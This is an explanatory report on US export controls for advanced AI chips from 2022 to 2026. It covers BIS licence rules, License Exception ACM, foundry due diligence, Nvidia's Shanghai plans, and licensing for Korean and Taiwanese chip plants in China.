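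BIS also introduced its headquarters test in this rule. A supplier needed a licence to send controlled chips anywhere if it knew that the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. For example, a Chinese cloud company could previously have bought H100s for a subsidiary's data centre in Germany and trained its models there. Under the rule, its supplier needed a licence, with a presumption of denial if the data centre was in one of the newly added countries.

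A company's headquarters can be hard to identify when the company has several layers of owners. BIS asked for comments on how to define "headquarters" and on whether suppliers could get the information they needed.

Foundries also had trouble telling whether a customer's design would become a controlled chip. BIS told them to treat an order as a warning sign if it came from a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country and was for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. A foundry can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying its manufacturing process's transistor density by the chip's area. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a chip of 600 square millimetres would have about 60 billion, so the foundry would have to investigate further or apply for a licence. If the estimate is too high because parts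 of the chip are less dense, the foundry can count the transistors in the design file instead.

### The general licences of 2023

BIS issued two new temporary general licences in October 2023, one for work related to chip-making tools and one for AI chips and computers. The second allowed the same manufacturing and distribution steps as in 2022, but BIS changed who could do the work and for whom.

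| | 2022 general licence | 2023 general licence for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 21 October 2022 to 7 April 2023 | 17 November 2023 to 31 December 2025 |
| Place of work | China | Countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6 |
| Headquarters test | Company not headquartered in D:1, D:5 or E | Recipient and its ultimate parent not headquartered in Macau or D:5 |
| Final users | Outside China | Outside the listed countries, and without a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or D:5 |
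| Work directed by Chinese companies | No separate restriction | Not allowed |

The 2022 wording left some doubt about whether an American company could send chips to a Chinese-owned assembly contractor, because the headquarters test seemed to apply to the company shipping the chips. The 2023 wording settled this by applying the test to the recipient. An American company could send chips to its own plant in Suzhou, or to a Taiwanese company's plant there, but not to a Chinese-owned contractor.

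The restriction in the last row concerned what BIS called "indigenous" development and production. A foreign-owned plant in China could not use the general licence to develop or produce a controlled item at the direction of a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Taiwanese-owned testing plant in Shanghai could therefore use the licence to test an American company's chips for export, but not to do the same work for a Chinese chip designer.

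For more than seven months between the two general licences, a company that wanted to continue the same work in China needed individual licences or had to do the work elsewhere. The second licence lasted longer, just over two years, which gave companies more reason to keep existing plants, but two years is still a short time to recover the cost of a new one.

### Chip plants in China

In section 744.23, BIS added a control that depends on what the recipient will do with an item, whereas the controls described so far depend on the chip or its technology. A company needed a licence to supply anything subject to the EAR if it knew the item would help develop or produce chips at a plant in China that made advanced chips, including logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer. The control could cover a simple pump or an ordinary computer that needed no licence for most other Chinese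 customers.

Companies asked whether the control also covered cooling systems, data storage and office networks at such a plant. BIS said that it covered only items the plant used to develop or produce chips, but that BIS took an "expansive view" of those activities. Suppliers therefore had to find out how the plant would use their equipment.

BIS set a presumption of denial for these licences too, but would consider applications case by case if the user was headquartered in the United States or a friendly country. A South Korean company's plant in China therefore had some chance of a licence to buy American equipment, while a Chinese competitor would probably be refused.

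The control applied to work at fabrication plants, so it did not by itself stop a Chinese company from designing a chip elsewhere. BIS separately restricted some designers by tightening the rules for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the chip designer Phytium. Foreign suppliers then needed licences to supply them with many products made with American technology or equipment.

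### American citizens and companies

Chinese plants also use equipment that is not subject to US export rules, such as Japanese machines with no significant American content. BIS could not control these machines directly, but it could control the Americans who helped to supply or maintain them. From 12 October 2022, "US persons" needed a licence to ship, deliver or service such items if this helped a plant in China to develop or produce advanced chips. The term includes American companies, as well as American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world. An American engineer working for a Japanese manufacturer would therefore need a licence to repair its machine at such a plant, but a Japanese colleague would not.

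The law allows BIS to control Americans' support for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes. BIS relied on this power, arguing that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons. One commenter asked why people who knew of no connection to weapons should need a licence because of what their work might involve. BIS answered that China's use of chips in weapons-related work justified a greater duty to find out whether a connection existed, and that applicants could explain why they believed there was none.

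In 2023 BIS limited this control to plants whose owner or ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. It also specified that the control covered Americans who authorised a shipment, made the delivery or serviced the equipment. It exempted clerical staff who only carried out other people's decisions, as well as the sharing of published information or fundamental research results. These changes made it easier for Americans to work in foreign-owned plants in China while keeping the restriction on helping Chinese-owned ones.

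Some companies had warned that foreign employers would stop hiring Americans or keep them out of ordinary business decisions. They also said an employer could often replace an American with someone else and make the same shipment. BIS replied that it did not intend to discourage hiring and that its clarifications should help. It did not address the possibility of replacement, which seriously weakens any control on people if other countries lack similar rules. Another commenter predicted that some Americans would give up their citizenship to continue working in China. BIS said it had no authority over immigration, but warned such people not to assume they could return.

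### Industry's objections to the general rules

BIS received 43 relevant comments on the October 2022 rule and sorted them into 78 topics. Several companies complained that the rule was too complex. One commenter thought only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and expected smaller firms to either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful business. BIS disagreed about how hard the rule was to understand but simplified the chip thresholds.

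Others wanted more time before new controls took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have allowed Chinese buyers to stockpile chip-making equipment and supercomputer parts. It gave 30 days' notice for most of the 2023 changes. Companies also feared that foreign manufacturers would remove American technology from their products to escape US jurisdiction, and that Chinese suppliers would gain customers. BIS acknowledged the risk of Chinese suppliers gaining customers and said it had targeted important items that China did not make. It declined to narrow the foreign direct product rules.

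One commenter argued that sending an item to a repair shop should not count as an in-country transfer, because the shop is not the item's end user and will return it. BIS disagreed. It considers repairing, storing or destroying an item to be a different end use from operating it, so handing a chip to another company for any of these purposes requires authorisation. But if a technician comes to the authorised user's site and the user keeps possession and control of the item, no transfer takes place.

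By the same reasoning, a company with a laboratory in Shenzhen could probably let a contractor test a board there without this counting as a transfer of the board. It would still need authorisation for any controlled technology it gave the contractor. If it sent the board out for testing or repair, it might be able to use a licence exception for temporary shipments, which BIS opened to AI chips in 2023 after a commenter asked for it.

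### What Nvidia moved out of China

By May 2023, Nvidia had moved testing, validation and distribution work out of China and Hong Kong, but it still had other operations there. In its quarterly report that month, it listed both, along with Israel, South Korea and Taiwan, among the places where it concentrated component manufacturing and the final assembly of its products.

A gap in its permissions gave the company a reason to move distribution in particular. The first general licence ended in April 2023, and the company's own permission to ship A100s and H100s through Hong Kong ended on 1 September. The second general licence, which would have covered a similar distribution business, did not take effect until eleven weeks later.

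The 2023 rule threatened to disrupt Nvidia's operations again. In its filing of 17 October, Nvidia warned that the new requirement might prevent it from finishing products on time or supporting existing customers, and that it might have to move some operations out of "one or more of the identified countries", which now included Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates as well as China. A company that had moved its testing from Shenzhen to Vietnam would again have been subject to the licence requirement, although it could have used the new general licence for chips going to customers elsewhere.

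Nvidia was warning of possible effects and did not estimate how long any delay might last. It had given a very similar warning about the H100 in August 2022, and began shipping that chip within a few months. In October 2023 it said that it might apply for licences for customers who needed the restricted products, but had no assurance that the government would grant them or decide in time. Nvidia expected no meaningful near-term effect on its financial results, because demand for its products was so strong elsewhere.

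## 2025 and 2026: a standing exception for chip manufacture, and checks on who designed the chip

In the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published two rules that changed how companies outside the United States design and make AI chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025 created License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), which lets companies in most of the world develop, produce and store controlled chips without applying for a licence. Unlike the temporary general licences of 2022 and 2023, ACM covers circuit design and has no end date, but companies cannot use it for work in China. A day later BIS published the foundry due diligence rule, which requires foundries and packaging companies to establish who designed an advanced chip, or how many transistors it has, before they deliver it without a licence.

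### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to every country. One reason BIS gave was that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where suppliers needed no licence. It also wanted companies to build the largest groups of chips, which they use to train the most advanced AI models, in places with a low risk of theft or diversion.

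A buyer's access to chips would have depended on its country. Companies based in close allies, such as South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could have received chips there under a licence exception. Applications for China and the other D:5 countries faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries, including Malaysia, could each have received licensed chips with a combined TPP of 790 million by the end of 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A separate exception allowed each buyer in those countries up to about 1,700 H100s a year. Data-centre operators that BIS had vetted could have received far more.

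These limits created a problem for manufacturers. Suppose a foundry in Taiwan sends chips to a plant in Malaysia, which mounts them on server boards for a customer in Germany. The foundry's shipment is a reexport, and if the plant hands the boards to a testing company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. The new rule would have required authorisation for both. The chips could also have used up part of Malaysia's allowance, even though nobody there would have used them for computing. The exception for small orders did not cover in-country transfers, so the plant could not have relied on it.

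BIS created ACM to reduce these effects on supply chains. Shipments under the exception did not count towards a country's limit.

### What ACM permits

ACM covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so one exception can authorise every step in the Malaysian example. BIS's *License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)*, the text of section 740.28, requires the recipient to be a private individual or company and excludes any company that a foreign government wholly owns or otherwise controls. A packaging plant that belongs to a Gulf state's investment fund therefore could not receive chips under ACM, even if it did the same work as a private competitor.

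The recipient can use the items for development, for production, or for storage before delivery to the final user. The recipient cannot be in Macau or a D:5 country, or have its headquarters or ultimate parent there. The finished products must go to customers outside those places "unless otherwise authorized", which appears to allow a sale to China that BIS has licensed separately.

The ACM exception covers chips, memory and servers, as well as design files and other technology. An American company could use it to send its engineers in Vietnam the layout of an H100-class chip and, later, samples for testing. The company would still need an individual licence to send the same files to its office in Shanghai. Nvidia's permission of September 2022 mattered mainly because it allowed development work in China, which ACM does not allow other companies to do.

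BIS distinguished making chips from computing with them by their ultimate end use. ACM does not cover chips that a company will use to train an AI model, or for any other purpose unrelated to developing, producing or storing controlled items. If the Malaysian plant receives 5,000 chips, it can mount them on boards, run test programs and store the boards in a warehouse, but it cannot rent idle boards to an AI company overnight, even if they stay in the building.

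It is less clear whether tests count as development, because engineers often check an AI chip by training a model on it. A short training run to find faults would plausibly count, since its purpose is to improve the chip, but training a model that the company then sells would not.

To make missing chips easier to detect, BIS requires companies to record how many controlled items enter and leave each facility, and to update the records at least every six months. If 5,000 chips arrived, 4,600 left and 300 are in the warehouse, the company has to explain what happened to the other 100. ACM does not require companies to send these records to BIS, so officials may learn of a discrepancy only if they inspect the plant or the company reports it. The records also would not reveal a plant that secretly rented out its boards, because they track where the chips are and not how they are used.

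### TSMC's chips in Huawei's processors

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart, found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in an Ascend 910B, an AI processor sold by the Chinese company Huawei. Since 2020, US rules had required TSMC, the world's largest foundry, to get a licence before making such chips for Huawei.

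TSMC told the US government about the discovery and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a die apparently matching the one in the Huawei processor. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. In November 2024 BIS sent TSMC an is-informed letter barring it from supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers.

The foundry due diligence rule followed two months later. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS wrote that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips "is not hypothetical". It described persistent attempts by Chinese organisations to get chips through intermediaries and shell companies, but did not discuss the Huawei case by name. In the same month, it added 16 organisations to the Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore.

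As in 2022, BIS first sent letters and then wrote a general rule. The new rule preserved any exemptions BIS had granted in the previous twelve months from licence requirements it had imposed by individual notice.

The case also affected users of Huawei's processors. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that in May 2025 BIS warned companies that using certain Ascend chips could violate US export controls, with penalties including imprisonment.

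### The presumption about advanced chips

BIS found that its 2023 warning sign for foundries, a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, missed some chips that could reach the thresholds in 3A090. A customer could order dies just under the limit and then pay another company to combine several in one package. The foundry might be unable to tell, because some contracts prevent foundries from examining a customer's design files, and a chip's performance is hard to work out from the files anyway.

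BIS therefore based the new rule on the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the number of dies in the package, which the chip's packager knows.

The rule applies to logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, and to any logic chip with non-planar transistors, whose current-carrying structures rise above the flat silicon surface. Most recent phone and laptop processors are covered. When a foundry or an OSAT company (which packages and tests chips for others) wants to export, reexport or transfer such a chip, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centres. Unless it can rebut the presumption, it must follow every licence requirement for an AI chip, even if the customer says the chip is for another use, such as a camera.

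A foundry can rebut the presumption by showing that BIS recognises the designer as "approved" or "authorised". It can also package the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attest that the package has few enough transistors. An approved OSAT company that packages the chip can make the same attestation. BIS initially approved 24 OSAT companies, including Amkor, ASE, Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

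The company estimates the number of transistors in a package by multiplying transistor density by area for each advanced logic die and adding up the results. Memory dies do not count towards the total.

A package with fewer than 30 billion transistors passes. If it contains no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation gives no separate figure for 2028. The higher limits allow for ordinary chips gaining transistors over time.

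### Approved and authorised designers

BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Boeing and Tesla. A foundry can accept a listed designer's statement about its chip's performance. Being listed does not exempt a designer's chips from control. Nvidia's H100, for example, is still fast enough to count as an AI chip under 3A090.a.

BIS expected many legitimate designers to be missing from the list and created authorised status for them.

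| | Approved designer | Authorised designer |
|---|---|---|
| How a company gets the status | US agencies vet it and BIS puts it on a public list | It meets the conditions and gives the foundry the required information |
| Headquarters | Anywhere except Macau and D:5 countries | Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5, which include most US allies |
| Ultimate parent's headquarters | Anywhere except Macau and D:5 countries | Anywhere except Macau and D:5 countries |
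| Foundry's reports to BIS | Not required | Quarterly |
| Duration | Until BIS changes or withdraws it | Originally until 13 April 2026, then for 180 days after applying for approval |

In its quarterly reports, the foundry names each authorised designer and lists which chips it sold to that company and how many. It also completes a form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. Some cover the company's basic credibility, such as whether it lacks a website or shares an address with a military site. Others cover whether its senior managers overlap with those of a company under US restrictions, whether it is ordering more chips than a firm of its size would need, and whether it is paying too much. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a warning sign that it must investigate before going ahead.

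The form would help expose a hastily created shell company. It would be less useful against an established designer that sells real products and secretly passes one of its chips to someone else. The quantities in the quarterly reports may reveal more about such companies, because BIS can compare a designer's orders with its known business.

BIS also required that the designer of a 3A090.a chip be approved or authorised before ACM can be used for that chip. A plant in Malaysia therefore cannot receive a powerful AI chip under the exception if the chip's designer has neither status.

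### A start-up takes its chip to a foundry

A start-up in Singapore with no Chinese owners has designed a chip that helps factory cameras spot faulty products. In mid-2025 it asks a foundry in Taiwan to make the chip with a 7-nanometre process. The process alone triggers the presumption, so the foundry has to treat the design as a data-centre AI chip until it can show otherwise.

The foundry first checks the designer. The start-up is not on the approved list, and it cannot be an authorised designer because Singapore is in neither group A:1 nor group A:5. A Dutch start-up with the same chip could have qualified straight away by supplying the information for the quarterly reports.

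The foundry then estimates that each die has 9 billion transistors, since the die measures 100 square millimetres and the process can fit about 90 million transistors into each square millimetre. The start-up plans to put two dies in each package, for a total of 18 billion. ASE, an approved OSAT company, agrees to package the chips and attests to that number. Its attestation rebuts the presumption, so the foundry can send the dies to ASE without a licence for AI chips.

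A year later the start-up wants a faster version with four dies and a total of 36 billion transistors, so ASE can no longer give the attestation. The new version may still be far too slow to meet the definition of an AI chip, but the start-up's measurements won't rebut the presumption because BIS has not approved the company as a designer. The start-up can apply for approval, go back to a smaller package, or ask the foundry to seek a licence if the delivery requires one.

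To apply for approval, the start-up must describe its owners, its links with governments and military organisations, and every advanced chip it expects to design, and must agree to inspections by US officials. A committee of several government departments decides, and a refusal does not create a new licence requirement. For the original list, the committee considered, among other factors, whether a company had bought advanced chips for a long time, and BIS said it would use the same factors for later decisions. That puts a new company at a disadvantage, although a firm that has not yet made a chip can apply if it has credible plans.

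### The rules after May 2025

Companies did not have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. On 13 May, BIS announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. But the rule stayed in the text of the EAR for another eighteen months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren formally asked the head of GAO to decide whether the press release was itself a rule.

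The confusion arose because the Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in China to another section of the EAR. Exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed with the rest of the rule. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reported that BIS said it still applied.

The foundry rule remained in force, but it probably had less practical effect. Rebutting the presumption matters only if a delivery would otherwise need a licence, and BIS was no longer enforcing the worldwide requirement. ACM was also less useful while companies could ship to Malaysia without a licence.

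In April 2026, days before many designers would have lost their authorised status, BIS moved the deadline from 13 April to 31 December. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) explained that companies needed more time to apply and officials needed more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to produce 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

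From 2027, a designer that has applied can keep its authorised status for only 180 days. The January 2025 rule counts those days from the application, so a company that applied on 1 December 2026 would keep the status until about 30 May 2027. Read literally, this penalises early applicants, because a company that applied in May 2026 and was still waiting at the end of the year would already have used up its 180 days. But the wording of the April extension could also mean that the period starts on 31 December.

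### The November 2026 rule

BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. It removed several licence exceptions and the controls on AI models but, according to Morrison Foerster, kept ACM.

The same rule made ACM more useful by adding a licence requirement for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, which both have large chip-packaging industries. The requirement excluded many American-owned recipients. Under its 2025 terms, ACM would allow a privately owned packaging plant in either country to keep receiving AI chips from recognised designers, but a data centre there could not use the exception to get the same chips for computing.

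BIS also made the presumption harder to rebut. It said in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it wanted oversight of companies from certain countries that have advanced chips made in third countries. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, a foundry can no longer rely on a transistor count from its own packaging operation or from an approved OSAT company if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or in one of the five added countries. For such a designer, the foundry can rebut the presumption only if the designer is approved or authorised.

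The start-up in Singapore can therefore no longer rely on ASE's attestation, even for the version with 18 billion transistors. Either the start-up needs approval from BIS, or the foundry needs a licence to deliver the chips to Singapore.

Chinese designers are worse off because they cannot become approved or authorised. Under the 2025 rule, a foundry in Taiwan could make a phone processor with 20 billion transistors for a Chinese company, as long as the foundry or an approved OSAT company packaged it and confirmed the transistor count. After the November rule, the foundry cannot rebut the presumption and needs a licence to deliver the processor to China. BIS introduced the control to find hidden AI chips, but it now also restricts ordinary advanced chips from Chinese designers.

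### Korean foundries and packaging companies

South Korean companies had two ways to benefit from the earlier rule. Samsung both makes and packages chips, so it could attest to the transistor count itself. Six Korean companies were among the 24 approved OSAT companies: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. According to 이, mainly small and medium-sized designers without approved status had used these routes, which the newspaper calls a "fast track".

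The Korean companies can still use their approved status for customers in most allied countries. They can no longer quickly clear orders for unapproved designers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, who must now wait for approval or a licence. The newspaper reported a concern about lost business the day after BIS released the rule, but gave no figures. The effect will depend on how much of the companies' advanced work comes from such designers and how quickly BIS approves them.

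The newspaper also described the scheme the change was meant to stop. Chinese investors would set up a company in South-East Asia, split an AI chip into parts with fewer transistors than the limit, and order the parts from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. An approved OSAT company would detect this if it assembled the whole package, but might miss it if the customer took several small, separately packaged chips and linked them later. This is a reason to check the designer as well as the chip.

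### Should foundries screen designers?

BIS argues that screening is efficient because the few foundries able to make these chips can report on a much larger number of designers. Screening also happens before anyone has the chips, whereas officials who discover a diversion after delivery may never recover them. The Huawei case supports this argument. TSMC dealt directly with the customer that placed the order, but learned where the dies had gone only after an outside company took a processor apart.

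The 2025 rule burdens many companies that have nothing to do with AI. BIS estimated that it would lead to 375 more licence applications a year and about 1,700 other submissions. In its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chip companies, asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI. The request is reasonable on technical grounds, since such chips have less than a third of the transistors that BIS itself allows. But an exemption based only on size would again make it possible to link many small chips, unless BIS also checked the quantities.

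The association also objected that a foundry needs the OSAT company's attestation before it can ship the dies to that company. At that point the OSAT company has not yet assembled the package, so it can only vouch for the planned design. The association also asked whether to count "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but keep the chip's surface flat during manufacture. Counting them could push a harmless chip over the limit.

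The association also wanted BIS to treat the subsidiaries of approved companies as approved, wherever they were, and warned that foreign competitors would otherwise take their business. For a subsidiary in China, this would mean relying on the American parent to supervise a plant in the country BIS is trying to keep the chips out of.

Its request about prototypes bears most directly on the difference between developing a chip and selling it. Designers often share the cost of a first production run by putting several designs on one silicon wafer, which yields a few hundred dies of each. The presumption applies to these dies as it does to a large commercial order. The association asked for an exemption, or at least a lighter procedure, for up to 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer in each run, because that few chips could not support serious AI work.

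That is a good argument if BIS is worried only about computing power. A few hundred dies would add little to a Chinese company's ability to train large models. But a designer orders prototypes to find out whether its design works, and a limit of 600 dies would not prevent that. After a successful test, the designer could take the design to another foundry, including one in China.

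## 2025 and 2026: foreign-owned laboratories and chip plants in China under licence

License Exception ACM does not cover work in China, so a foreign company that designs or makes advanced chips there needs some other permission, unless it does only work that US rules do not restrict. In 2025, two senators objected to a research centre that Nvidia was reportedly planning in Shanghai, and BIS withdrew the standing permissions that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had used to equip their plants in China.

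### Nvidia's plans for Shanghai

The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Nvidia planned to open a research centre in Shanghai. According to TechNode's summary of that report, *Nvidia reportedly plans to establish research center in Shanghai* (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had proposed the centre to the city's mayor, Gong Zheng, and the city government had expressed initial support. Staff would adapt products for Chinese customers and contribute to Nvidia's worldwide work on chip design verification, product optimisation and autonomous driving. Nvidia already employed about 2,000 people in Shanghai, mainly in sales and support.

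Design verification comes closest to what the export rules control. Verification engineers check, largely by simulation, that a circuit will work as intended before a foundry makes it, so they have to read at least part of the design. Nvidia needs a licence to send that part of the design to Shanghai if the chip is fast enough to fall under 3A090, but may not need one for a slower chip.

In a statement to CNBC, which NBC San Diego republished, a spokesperson denied that Nvidia had sent GPU designs to China for engineers there to adapt to the export rules. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. Nvidia also told China Daily that it was only renting new offices for existing employees, who needed room to return to work after the pandemic (Shi, *Nvidia clarifies Shanghai expansion plans*, 2025). It said the scope of their work would not change.

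The first statement is narrow. An engineer in Shanghai could still verify a design without modifying it, or modify it for a reason other than export controls. The second statement is broader, but it is reassuring only to people who know what the existing staff were doing. Some of the work in China had once involved a controlled chip, because the US government allowed Nvidia in September 2022 to continue developing the H100 there.

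### The senators' letter

On 28 May 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Huang. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), they asked what the engineers would do, which chips they would design, how many would be Chinese nationals and how the work would differ from what Nvidia already did in China. They also asked how Nvidia would protect its chip designs and CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, and what it would do if Chinese officials demanded technology in return for market access. They gave Nvidia until 20 June to answer.

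The senators also asked whether Nvidia meant to make its chips substantially better at AI while staying below the export thresholds. That is legal, and Nvidia had done something similar with the A800 and H800, but the senators argued that a centre devoted to it might violate "the spirit, if not the written word" of the rules. BIS has usually dealt with such chips by changing the rules for everyone or by sending the company a letter. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, now needed a licence.

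Huang responded the next day at a press conference in Berkeley, California, where he confirmed that Nvidia would continue its research operations in Shanghai, according to Nextgov's *NVIDIA to keep Shanghai operations despite lawmaker concerns* (2025). Warren and Banks later challenged him on a different subject. Reuters (2026) reported in March that they had asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's remarks to journalists in 2025 had misled the officials who decided on Nvidia's licences to sell chips to China.

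### Do foreign laboratories train their Chinese competitors?

The senators argued that Nvidia's most valuable property is its designs and know-how, which can leave a laboratory without a licence or physical evidence. They also argued that the centre would train people who later work for Chinese companies. They quoted a Shanghai job advertisement for someone to "guide the development of next-generation deep learning hardware and software", and cited Microsoft, Intel and Biren Technology as precedents. They wrote that former Nvidia employees in China had founded Biren, a Chinese GPU company now under US sanctions.

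Biren is the most relevant of the three because it makes a competing product. But it was founded well before the reported plan for a new centre. At most, it shows that people could already learn enough in Nvidia's existing Chinese offices to start a rival, or had learned enough elsewhere. The Intel precedent is weaker because the article the senators cited for it is about investments by Intel's venture capital arm in 43 Chinese technology companies, not about training.

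The reply to the senators is that these engineers would otherwise work for Chinese firms. If Nvidia closed its Shanghai office, most of its staff would presumably look for jobs in the same city, where chip design firms would be glad to hire them. While they work for Nvidia, their work goes into American products.

The strength of this reply depends on what the engineers learn, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an engineer spends five years at Nvidia and then five at a Chinese chip designer, instead of all ten at the Chinese company. The Chinese company gains only if the time at Nvidia more than doubles what the engineer contributes per year. If only half of Nvidia's engineers ever make the move, those who do have to be more than four times as productive for Chinese companies to gain overall. Few jobs improve people that much, so the reply looks fairly strong for general engineering skill.

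The calculation assumes that every engineer would otherwise have joined a Chinese chip designer, though some would have gone abroad or into another industry. It also assumes that knowledge stays with one person, but an engineer who knows how Nvidia solved a difficult problem in connecting thousands of chips can explain the solution to a hundred colleagues in an afternoon. The senators have the better argument about this kind of knowledge, which is also the kind that a licence requirement for design technology can cover.

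Neither side has produced the figures that would settle the matter, such as how many engineers leave Nvidia's Chinese offices each year, where they go and what they had access to. The United States already accepts a similar risk at home, because the chip controls do not require a licence to show a design to a Chinese engineer in California.

### Validated end-user status

Samsung makes NAND memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix, the other large South Korean memory company, makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. DRAM is a computer's fast working memory, while NAND keeps its data when the power is off and is used for storage in phones, laptops and AI data centres. TSMC makes processors and other logic chips in Nanjing. All these plants depend on American equipment, which the October 2022 rule restricted for advanced plants in China, including those making NAND with 128 or more layers of memory cells and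 the advanced logic plants described earlier.

The US government first gave the foreign-owned plants waivers and then, in 2023, gave them more lasting permission by expanding the validated end-user scheme, which BIS had created in 2007. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with other agencies where appropriate, approves a company, the goods it may receive and the sites that may receive them. Samsung could therefore order an approved machine from any American manufacturer without waiting for the manufacturer to get a licence.

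On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it was ending this arrangement for chip plants in China. Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries from the list, effective 31 December, along with Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), which SK Hynix had agreed to buy from Intel in 2020. TSMC did not appear in the notice, but according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, TSMC announced that its Nanjing plant would lose its status on the same date.

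BIS gave fairness as its main reason. In its 2025 press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*, the agency called the scheme a "Biden-era loophole" and pointed out that no American-owned plant in China had the same privilege. That label fits the 2023 expansion better than the scheme itself, which was already sixteen years old by then.

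BIS also said it intended to grant licences that would let the companies operate their existing plants, but not licences to "expand capacity or upgrade technology". Under this policy, a replacement pump for a machine in Xi'an should get a licence, but a machine for a new production line should not.

### The annual licences for 2026

Without further changes, each supplier would have had to apply separately for its shipments. BIS estimated this would add 1,000 licence applications a year and 495 hours of paperwork, or about half an hour per application. That figure covers filling in the form but not the wait for an answer, which worried the companies more. Fortune (2025) reported that officials already had many applications to handle and were looking for ways to reduce the burden. Taiwan's economics ministry said the change would make operations in Nanjing less predictable.

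The solution was a one-year licence for each company's Chinese plants. The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reported the approvals for the two Korean companies on 30 December, a day before their old status ended. TSMC received a licence for its Nanjing plant and said it let suppliers deliver controlled items "without the need for individual vendor licenses", as Jin and Lee reported in *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China* (2025).

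Like validated end-user status, the new licences cover many suppliers with one approval, but they expire and limit quantities. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* that they allow certain equipment but exclude equipment for upgrading technology or increasing capacity.

TSMC has less at stake than the Korean companies. According to heise's *Fab in China*, TSMC's Nanjing plant makes chips with 16-nanometre and older processes, and brought in about 2.4 per cent of the company's revenue in 2024. Samsung and SK Hynix make a sizeable share of their output in China. A ban on upgrades is also serious for a memory company even if its plant keeps running, because memory makers compete on cost and reduce it by moving to newer processes.

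Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reported in August that both companies were nevertheless upgrading existing production lines at their Chinese NAND plants and increasing their spending on equipment there through 2027. Read strictly, BIS's policy seems to rule out such upgrades when the equipment needs a US licence. The licences may allow more than the press release suggested, or the companies may be buying equipment that US rules do not cover. Export licences are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which.

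### The empty cleanroom in Dalian

SK Hynix and BIS disagree about what counts as expansion. In 2023 SK Hynix built a cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chips are made, in Dalian, and part of it is empty. The company wants to fill the space with American equipment. According to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026), the company argues that this would not add capacity because the room already exists. US officials regard the equipment as a possible expansion or upgrade.

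The officials' reading is more natural, since the room can't produce memory chips until machines are installed. But the company spent the money while it had validated end-user status, so it had reason to expect that it could bring in the equipment later.

The dispute became tied to an investment in the United States. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and wanted to use revenue from a larger Dalian plant to help pay for them. Solidigm executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, seemed excited about the New York project at the first meeting. In the last week of October, Kessler repeated at another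 meeting that the United States did not want more American tools going to China to upgrade or expand plants.

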